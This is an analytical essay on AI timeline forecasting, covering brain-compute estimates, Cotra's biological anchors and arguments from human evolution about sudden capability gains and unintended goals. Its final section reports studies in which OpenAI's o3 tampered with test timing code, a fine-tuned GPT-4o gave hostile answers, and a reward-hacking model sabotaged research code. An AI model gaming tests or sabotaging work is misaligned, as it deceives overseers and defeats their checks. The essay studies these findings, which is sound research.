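In his essay, Yudkowsky invents a dialogue in which a character called Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI, meaning AI with general human ability, will arrive around 2010. The real Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Ten years later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he summarized the earlier book's forecast: "humanlike performance was rescheduled for ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years", which means about 2028.

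He passed over the supercomputer because, he wrote in 1998, nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". His hardware forecast was good, and even a little cautious. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured their combined speed at over 10¹³ operations per second.

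Moravec forecast machine intelligence as well as hardware. He wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines running 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He had watched programs that read print, recognised speech and steered vans improve as computers got faster, and he expected programs to keep improving this way until they matched human intelligence. In a 1978 magazine article he suggested that a crash programme might succeed in as little as ten years, but he later raised this to twenty years, and to forty in his 1988 and 1998 books.

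Yudkowsky has the date wrong, since 2010 was when Moravec expected a supercomputer to be fast enough. But he is right that Moravec inferred intelligence from hardware, and that this inference needs a defence that evidence about the retina cannot provide.

### Four ways to measure a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

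Carlsmith's *mechanistic method* adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives a range from 10¹³ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He found this range plausible and thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones.

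Moravec's *functional method* estimates the computing power needed to imitate one part of the brain that machines can already imitate, then scales that estimate up to the whole brain. Carlsmith considered two parts, the retina and the visual cortex. He gave the method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and neuroscientists are unsure what the visual cortex is doing. Some recent network models of retinal neurons also suggested higher computing requirements than Moravec's programs had.

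For the *limit method* he turned to physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum for the energy it takes to erase one bit of information, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bits per second. If every operation that matters erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more than about that many operations. The *communication method*, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, uses the amount of information that neurons send each other as a sign of how much they can compute.

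Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he gave less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. None of the four methods finds the minimum that a machine needs, because the best way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way. His estimates also assume that somebody has the right software, which might be very hard to create.

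The computers of 2020 show how much depends on this condition. A graphics chip that cost about $10,000 ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times the speed required in *Mind Children* for a machine at that price. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times Carlsmith's central figure. Anyone who dated human-level AI by hardware alone should have expected it by then. One missing part was training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

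### From running a brain to training one

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to fill in this missing step in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model using 2020 algorithms. She called a model transformative if, roughly, it could raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her figures are the best-known *biological anchors*, estimates based on a biological quantity of the computation needed for human-level AI.

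Three of her six anchors start from the size of the brain and use the formula

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training computation. $F$ is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time in which it does what a person does in a second. Cotra set this at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. $P$ is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples that a model of this size needs, which she extrapolated from experiments with smaller networks. $H$ is the *effective horizon length*, or how much experience the model has to go through before it finds out whether it did well. A model that guesses the next word finds out immediately, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait a year.

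If the horizon is 8.8 subjective hours, or about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, each example takes 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Cotra's median total for this case was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so the model would train on about 10¹⁴ examples. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could be anything from one second to several years, so she split the range into three.

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Median training FLOP | Weight |
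|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, with a penalty | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
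| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no figure | 10% |

The lifetime anchor has the simplest sum. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}$$

Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) in a lifetime. The training run that used the most computation in 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³. Developers have since used well over 10²⁴, and outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ to be enough for a transformative model. She multiplied it by about a thousand, then raised the median to 10²⁸ because companies would probably have built such a model already if it took so little computation.

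Some of her reasons for the factor of a thousand came from machine learning. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play, yet neither was close to transformative. Another reason was an analogy. Her adviser Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as kidneys and leaves, and found that the artificial versions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make and used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Cotra likened training a network to making a kidney, and running the network to powering the kidney. But a kidney has no obvious mechanism in common with a learning algorithm. The comparison is some evidence of how engineers usually fare against evolution, but a factor of a thousand is a lot to infer from it, and the evidence from GPT-3 and AlphaStar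 was more relevant.

Cotra's evolution anchor estimates the computation that evolution has used since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She assumed a typical population of 10²¹ animals, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. This total doesn't show whether evolution's gains came suddenly. Cotra thought engineers could probably use less computation, since natural populations were much larger than a search for intelligence required and survival is a noisy test of ability.

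She then combined the anchors and projected when somebody could afford the computation. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the result in *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Some other accounts give the median as 2050 or 2053.

### What happened to the growth rate

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) asks why the forecast's median in the 2050s now seems too late. He blames the growth of effective compute, which Cotra had expected to multiply by about 3.6 a year but which multiplied by about 10.7. Alexander gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for the evolution anchor, where Cotra has 10⁴¹, but his argument does not depend on that figure.

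His figures come from John Crox's 2025 review of a related model. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's work by letting AI systems speed up AI research in the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox replaced Davidson's assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI, the model gave 2030.

The effect on dates is easy to work out. The distance from the roughly 10²³ FLOP of the largest runs by 2020 to the middle of Cotra's distribution, around 10³⁵, is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute multiplies by $g$ each year, covering that distance takes

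$$\text{years} = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

This is about 22 years when $g$ is 3.6 and about 12 years when it is 10.7, so the date moves from around 2042 to around 2032.

The first of these dates does not match Cotra's median of 2052. To cover twelve orders of magnitude by then, effective compute would have to grow by only about 2.4 times a year on average, so a rate of 3.6 times a year can at most describe the early years of her forecast. Companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets for three decades, and the same caution applies to a rate of 10.7 times a year.

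The published component figures are more consistent. Epoch's annual growth factors are 3.6 for actual computation and 3.0 for algorithms, and their product is 10.8, or 10.7 allowing for rounding. Alexander uses 3.6 both for Cotra's expected growth in effective compute and for Epoch's observed growth in actual computation. If both are right, and Cotra expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, she expected actual computation to grow by a factor of 2.8 a year. Correcting only her estimate for actual computation would move the date from 2042 to 2038, while correcting only her estimate for algorithms would move it to 2033. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale, which supports Alexander's diagnosis.

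Cotra said she had spent the least time on this parameter. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation a network needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3 because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at a transformative model. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went the wrong way. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

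### Was the biology sound?

We cannot yet tell whether the analogy with the brain worked. We can check the growth rate against records, but nobody has trained a transformative model, so we cannot check how much computation one takes. Alexander comes close to concluding that the analogy was sound and that the error lay in an ordinary measurement, the growth rate. He writes that the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go, but the second of these is only an impression.

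The table below shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it started at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grew steadily.

| Anchor | Growing 3.6-fold a year | Growing 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, developers have already passed the lifetime anchor's median, including the penalty, and the world economy is not growing by 30% a year. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, but it isn't decisive, because even if the anchor is right, there was a 50% chance that the median would not be enough. The other anchors have not yet been tested. If transformative AI arrives in 2028 and compute has kept growing, the short-horizon anchor will look best. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, all six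 will look too low.

Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change Cotra's median, but this doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is right. Fast growth also makes errors about the brain affect the forecast date less. By Cotra's reckoning, a tenfold error in the brain's processing rate becomes roughly a hundredfold error in training computation, because a larger model also needs more examples. That shifts the date by less than four years at the slower growth rate and by about two at the faster one, so the forecast depends mostly on the growth rate.

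Alexander also uses METR's measurements to rule out the short horizon, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the economy. But METR's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience a model needs for each lesson during training. Some researchers Cotra spoke to thought that predicting what comes next, which gives immediate feedback, might account for most of the computation in training, and that the skills learned this way would carry over to longer tasks. Language models learned mainly by such prediction, and they can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although developers also train these systems on longer tasks and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much that contributes.

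Alexander is right about which parameter failed, but the claim that the biology was sound remains untested. Five years of data were enough to expose and correct the error about algorithms, but no comparable data exist for how much computing power is needed. The first clear observation may be the arrival of the system that people were trying to forecast.

### Does required computation depend on what people know?

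Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, thinks the method fails even if the growth rate is right. In his view, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes at each level of knowledge. We can plot only the first. The brain shows how much computation evolution needed, but engineers will use different methods, so we can't infer from it how much they will need.

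Yudkowsky compares dating human-level AI by the brain's computing power to dating it by the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody thinks that human-level AI became possible when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. We reject that argument because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky says they also use computation in completely different ways, and that we take the argument from computing power seriously only because we know less about that difference.

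The comparison shows that a forecast cannot rest only on the fact that brains and AI systems use the same resource. But researchers have repeatedly found that AI systems improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more computation, and they have no such finding for power. That is a reason to centre a forecast on computation, but it does not show that the brain's amount is the right amount, because all those experiments compared one AI system with another.

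Yudkowsky added that estimates based on anchors tend to be too high. People rarely forget a good method, so the least computation known to be enough to build a mind falls over time. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that developers would move to an approach that "eats computing power in a different way", rather than simply do the same thing with less computation. He also tested her assumption against the past. Halving at that rate would make the methods of 2021 about 50 times as efficient as those of 2006, which implies that researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation could have matched anything done in 2021, a conclusion he found absurd.

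A comparison of chess programs gives his argument some support. With a modern program, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. But no realistic amount of extra computation would make the 1995 winner as good as a program from 2015. The gain from better algorithms depends on the level of performance at which we measure it, and a single yearly multiplier conceals this. Cotra's low estimate went wrong because she took it from an easy task.

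Alexander thinks progress has mostly been smooth, as Cotra expected. The one exception he sees came around 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computation each time a model runs. He considers this too small a change to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. A critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 thought it was exactly what Yudkowsky had been talking about. The critic said that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, so much of the recent improvement must have come from something else.

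The critic is right that a forecast built on training computation misses gains made when the model runs. Other readers answered that these gains are limited, because a model that reasons for long enough soon costs more than hiring a person. Whether or not reasoning at run time counts as a new paradigm, it brought capabilities sooner than training computation alone would suggest. Yudkowsky had said such estimates would be wrong in this direction.

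The critic also objected to averaging. When we multiply several rough guesses, the errors partly cancel, so five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give an answer wrong by a factor of about five. This works only if each guess has some connection with the truth. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor happened in animals like nematodes, and it's hard to see why the number of such animals should affect how much computation engineers need. Averaging such a figure with better ones widens the range of dates without adding information.

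Yudkowsky better predicted the direction of the error, and nobody has answered his complaint about the missing link between brains and machines. But his approach gives no date either, because he thought nobody could time the arrival of human-level AI until shortly before it happened. A forecaster planning for the next decade would learn more from Cotra's model with its growth rate corrected than from Yudkowsky's view, as long as she treats the anchors as guesses.

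### Birds, planes and the missing part

People also use the brain to argue for late dates. They say it is immensely complicated, nobody understands it, and it is far more efficient than any computer, so machines must be a long way from matching it. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to flight. Someone in 1900 could have said the same about birds, whose wings and muscles were complicated, whose balance in the air nobody understood, and who used very little energy to fly. Yet aeroplanes flew soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight, with a much simpler design than a bird's.

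In Kokotajlo's comparison, computation corresponds to the engine. He argued that once developers have enough of it, they may find a workable design by trial and error without understanding the brain. He used this mainly to attack the argument from complexity, and offered it only as weak support for expecting human-level AI at around the amount of computation a human brain performs in a lifetime.

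The attack succeeds because the inference "nature's version is complicated and mysterious, so ours will take a long time" failed for flight, and one clear failure is enough to show that it isn't reliable.

The analogy gives much weaker support for a date. Flight is only one case, and we already know how it turned out. Power was also not enough to achieve it. Langley's machine, which fell into the Potomac in 1903, had an engine of about 50 horsepower, while the Wrights flew with about 12. The Wrights had learned to shape and steer a wing on their gliders before they added an engine. Several years ago, developers began training AI systems with more computation than a brain performs in a human lifetime. These systems can do a great deal, but they have not yet transformed the economy. We might expect this if computation is necessary but not sufficient.

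### Bounds rather than dates

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's work on different grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. The AI researcher Ege Erdil has also used the brain to set bounds. Setting a bound requires a weaker analogy, because it assumes only that engineers should not need much more computation than nature, not that they need the same amount.

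The strongest bound is on the computation needed to run an AI system. A brain exists, obeys the laws of physics, and uses 20 watts, so human-level thought cannot require more computation than a brain can perform. Carlsmith's 10²¹ FLOP/s is a generous upper limit on that computation. This bound rebuts the claim that human-level AI would take an impossible amount of hardware, but it does not show how long people will take to write the software.

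A bound on the computation needed for training is less secure. Cotra gave a 90% chance that the computation in her evolution anchor, or less, would be enough even with the algorithms of 2020, because engineers could, at worst, repeat what evolution did. But she counted only the computation inside nervous systems, and repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world in which the animals lived, bred and died. That takes little computation for simple tasks, but simulating an environment rich enough to produce intelligence might take more than simulating the animals. Intelligence may also have evolved by luck, in which case a second attempt with the same computation could fail. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of the anchor and makes an alternative estimate from thermodynamics.

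The brain's computing power doesn't set a lower bound on what human-level AI needs. Yudkowsky points out that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in billions of sequential steps, and that some tasks take much less computation when done in sequence. He also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy physically required for its computation. Engineers might therefore build human-level AI with less computation than the brain uses, just as a calculator needs far less computation than a person to multiply two numbers.

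Even a sound upper bound on computation gives only a loose bound on the date. At the recent pace, effective compute would reach the evolution anchor around 2037. Better algorithms would supply only part of that growth, and developers would also need about five billion times as much actual computation as AlphaStar used. AlphaStar's training cost about a million dollars, so at 2020 prices this would cost around fifty times what the world produces in a year. Chips will get cheaper, but a forecaster would have to estimate how much cheaper and by when, which requires studying chip manufacturing rather than the brain.

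## What does human evolution tell us about sudden gains and goals in AI?

People reason from evolution to AI by counting the computation that evolution used, but also by drawing lessons from how human minds turned out. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes in a short time, which leads some forecasters to expect sudden gains in AI. Humans also do not try to leave as many descendants as possible, although natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants. This leads some forecasters to expect AI systems to pursue goals that their developers never intended. Either inference can hold even if the other fails.

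### From apes to sudden gains

The argument about speed has five steps:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution.
2. The two species' brains still have most of their structure in common, although a human's is about four times larger.
3. Humans can do far more than four times as much. They have landed on the moon, and chimpanzees have not.
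4. So a modest change to a mind can bring an enormous gain in ability.
5. AI developers change their systems much faster than evolution changed apes, so AI ability may at some point leap within months or less.

Yudkowsky set out a detailed version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks the two species differ mostly in how their brains work, so he does not rely on the difference in brain size, which in his words "tells us very little". Organs can change size quickly when selection favours it, so if making an early ancestor's brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner.

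Developers have since come close to testing whether size alone brings a leap. A network four times larger needs about sixteen times the training computation. At its recent growth rate, effective compute increases by that factor about every fourteen months. On METR's long-run trend, the time horizon rose about fourfold in each such period. That is fast, but the curve shows no sudden leap like the one that separated humans from apes.

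Yudkowsky has better evidence about whether improvements to a mind continue to help. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy would have led to a smaller brain, freeing energy for the rest of the body. Our ancestors' brains grew as they improved, so more thinking must have kept helping them survive and reproduce. This growth also did not slow much in its later stages. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

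Natural selection did all this by a very slow method. A helpful mutation spreads through a population in roughly

$$\frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

generations, where $N$ is the size of the population and $s$ is the advantage. A mutation worth 3% therefore takes about 768 generations to spread through 100,000 animals, and it has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. A programmer can write a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should find the road to human-level minds no harder than natural selection did, and that an AI capable of improving itself would speed up as it went.

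This evidence supports fast progress more than a sudden leap. If each stage of human evolution was about as hard as the one before, people who work faster than evolution should make fast but fairly even progress. Predicting a leap requires the further assumption that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. Human evolution gives no evidence about when that will happen, because our ancestors never redesigned their own brains.

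### What natural selection was selecting for

In a 2018 blog post, Paul Christiano disputed the inference from ape evolution to AI development. His reply is now called the *Changing selection pressures argument*. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at technology or at passing on knowledge, so natural selection did little to improve those abilities. Once they began to matter, a few simple changes might have improved them greatly. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so they should find such improvements as they go and leave no large one undiscovered.

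Christiano argues that a process can produce smooth improvement on the measure it selects for and abrupt improvement on another. Evolution selected apes for reproductive success, and technology was a by-product. By-products of human engineering often change abruptly too.

Richard Ngo, who gave the argument its name in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), thought it plausible but far from convincing. The argument requires that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave these claims probabilities of 50% and 30%, and stressed how rough the figures were. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%.

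Ngo's doubts about developers came partly from history. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple neural networks, most of the field dismissed neural networks, which now dominate it. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

He pointed out, too, that culture can take off abruptly even if the abilities behind it improve smoothly. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$. The skill then passes through

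$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

learners on average before someone gets it wrong. Raising $p$ from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain from 10 to 20, and at 99% it reaches 100. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent working through a long task, if each step has a constant chance of going wrong. Small gains in reliability can then bring large gains in the length of task it finishes.

Ngo's most useful objection was that developers want useful systems but can train only on what they can measure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and its other skills came as by-products, much as technology did for apes. Developers still favour tasks that a computer can score. The systems in METR's latest update did well on such tasks but designed no useful evaluations. Abilities that are hard to measure have lagged behind, which supports Ngo's premise, but they have not yet made the sudden gains his conclusion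 would suggest.

### Culture and the "sharp left turn"

In 2022 Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, gave the name *sharp left turn* to a feared event in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread across many fields, while the methods that had kept its goals in line with its developers' wishes stop working. People who expect this often cite human evolution, in which natural selection worked slowly for hundreds of millions of years and then produced brains that gained abilities far faster than selection ever had.

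*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the sudden gain in human abilities to culture. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose almost all of it when they die. Only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on part of what they learned through speech, example and, later, writing.

Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while the genes make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, brains had been learning quickly for a very long time, and progress sped up because culture passed on more of what they learned, not because brains suddenly became much better.

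Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste to stop. Developers put most of their computation into a single large run, rather than training billions of separate models and deleting each one, and they use small models to plan that run. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its computation. Developers do usually train each new model from scratch. But if each model takes ten times the computation of the last, all the earlier ones together took only about 11% as much as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on), so recovering all of that work would bring only a small gain.

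Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering new data to train themselves on. He expects either route to bring a smaller jump than culture did, and to leave people more room for experiments along the way. He concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting the pace of AI.

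### Is the human leap evidence at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He asks us to imagine that human civilisation had developed through slow, steady gains over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that anyone who learned this would worry less about a sharp left turn, so learning the opposite should make us worry at least a little more.

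Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope reintroduced the analogy. AI systems that do AI research resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, and AI systems that gather training data resemble parents and teachers. The gains might take a few years to build up, but that is short compared with the millennia of farming or the centuries of industry, and Mowshowitz would still call the change sharp.

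Another critic rejected Pope's account of the past. Animals have many ways of passing on what they acquire, including imitation, teaching and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when it performs an action with its hands and when it sees the same action, which suggests that imitation was already possible. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that animals went without most of the benefit for so long. The decisive event may have been the start of culture itself, as a second kind of evolution in which ideas compete and spread, or it may have been fire or easier cooperation.

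A reader answered that these channels are far weaker than speech, and that beavers do not improve their dam designs from one generation to the next. This defends the idea that human culture was special, but it does not establish that culture explains the whole leap. Pope's argument begins with the condition "if we understand the mechanism".

The same critic doubted that AI training is free of waste. A chatbot such as GPT-4 doesn't remember in one conversation what a person explained to it in another. A method that let models keep what they learn from each of millions of conversations might produce a gain of the kind Pope said was missing, though nobody knows how large it would be.

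Pope replied to Mowshowitz in terms of the likelihood ratio. Let $G$ be the claim that learning systems tend to make leaps like the human one. In Soares's argument, the human leap is almost impossible if $G$ is false. Pope treats it as almost certain whether or not $G$ is true, because he thinks culture would have produced it either way. The ratio is then about one, and the leap is no evidence for $G$. He added that evolution and AI development share some causes, but these combine differently. More learning brings more ability in both. In AI this predicts the steady gains developers already see, while in evolution it predicts a leap as soon as a vast amount of previously lost learning starts to add up.

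His reasoning is valid, but it requires near-certainty about prehistory. Suppose, for illustration, that $G$ would make the leap certain, and that without $G$ the leap was certain if the culture account is right and had a 10% chance if it is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of the culture account gets a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would raise a 20% belief in $G$ to about 22%. Someone who is 50% sure gets a ratio of 1.8, which would raise it to 31%. Pope is right that the leap is weak evidence for $G$, though it is still some evidence, as Mowshowitz says.

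Pope and Yudkowsky agree on method more than their followers might expect. In 2013 Yudkowsky listed a dozen histories of growth, from chess programs to scientific papers, and warned against picking the one that looks most like AI. He wanted a causal model that would explain them all. Such a model would draw attention to the share of AI research that AI systems already do. One measure of this is OpenAI's records of how often its agents complete research tasks. Long before anyone settles what happened to early humans, such figures will show whether AI research is speeding itself up.

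### From reproduction to unintended goals

The argument about goals also has five steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds by one standard, which was how well they spread their genes.
2. It gave people desires for food, sex, status and so on, which served that standard in the conditions of the time. It did not give them a desire to spread their genes.
3. When people gained new powers, they satisfied these desires in ways that do not spread genes, such as contraception.
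4. Training shapes an AI system in a similar way, by favouring behaviour that scores well and not by installing a chosen goal.
5. So a capable AI system will probably want something other than what its developers trained it for, and this may become visible only when it gains new powers.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot predict what their AI systems will come to want, and they use human evolution as an analogy. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and then they invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an observer who knew only what natural selection favored could not have predicted sucralose.

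Steps 1 to 3 refute the idea that a process which selects for something must produce minds that want it, since one counterexample is enough. The book's critics mostly accept this. Whether the "probably" in step 5 follows depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

Pope thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and that a single human life is a closer one. Genes build a brain that learns and set what it finds rewarding, but a person's beliefs and plans come from experience. People in the Stone Age and people today are therefore products of separate training runs of similar brains on different data, rather than one trained system moved to a new environment. A modern child likes ice cream because she has eaten it and enjoyed it, as one would expect of a system that learns from reward.

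If that is right, people's indifference to their genes was predictable, because evolution never rewarded anyone during life for caring about them. During training, AI developers can repeatedly reward or penalise the behaviour they are interested in. This difference makes the evolutionary case less alarming.

Mowshowitz did not find this reassuring because, on Pope's account, what a system ends up wanting depends heavily on the details of its data and training, and developers will keep changing both as systems grow more capable. He also noted that Pope often uses parallels between humans and AI when they suggest a good outcome. Pope answered that brains and neural networks share mechanisms that play the same role in each, while evolution and AI training do not. That is a fair standard, but it also allows parallels that suggest a bad outcome. For example, some of what children learn from praise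 and punishment is how to avoid getting caught.

### Did evolution succeed after all?

Jacob Cannell drew the opposite conclusion from human evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He considers humans a triumph by the standard of how many copies of its genes a species has made, and estimates that they score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. He treats contraception as a detail, and compares judging evolution by it to criticising one part of a machine that works superbly. In his comparison with AI, human extinction would correspond to a score of zero, far below what evolution achieved.

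His critics answered that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large numbers. A gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less than before, will spread until every animal has it, even if the species then dies out. By this relative standard, the people with the most freedom to choose often do badly, because they have fewer children than others. One critic added that no search can ever fail if we define its goal as whatever it produced.

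Cannell replied that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure, so the choice does not matter. Others pointed out that women worldwide still had about 2.3 children on average, above the 2.1 or so that keeps the population stable, and that groups who avoid having children are replaced by groups who want them.

The two sides can both be right, because they are mostly measuring different things. Cannell measures the outcome so far, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe what people want. But the outcome offers little reassurance about AI, because humans carry the genes whose copies make up evolution's score. As long as people look after themselves and have some children, the score stays high. AI systems do not carry human welfare inside them in this way, so they could prosper by their own standards while people did badly. We can't learn from the human case how likely that is.

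### What trained models have shown

Researchers can now test AI systems directly to learn whether training gives developers what they intended, so they don't have to rely on the analogy with human evolution. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on some of its tests, for example by tampering with the code that timed its programs. When METR asked o3 whether one such trick was what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. The system could describe the intended goal but still did something else, just as people who understand natural selection still use contraception.

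The resemblance is only partial, because contraception lowers a person's reproductive fitness, while cheating raised o3's score on the test. That score differed from what the developers wanted to measure. A closer match to contraception would be a model that does something no part of its training rewarded.

Two studies from 2025 come closer to that. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on real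 coding exercises. It learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage research code in 12% of test runs, although nobody had rewarded sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

These results support the general claim in step 5 that goals can come out wrong in ways developers did not plan. They also favour Pope's view of the mechanism, because how the models turned out depended on what they learned from particular data, and changing a sentence or two changed the result. Natural selection could not correct human desires in this way within a lifetime.

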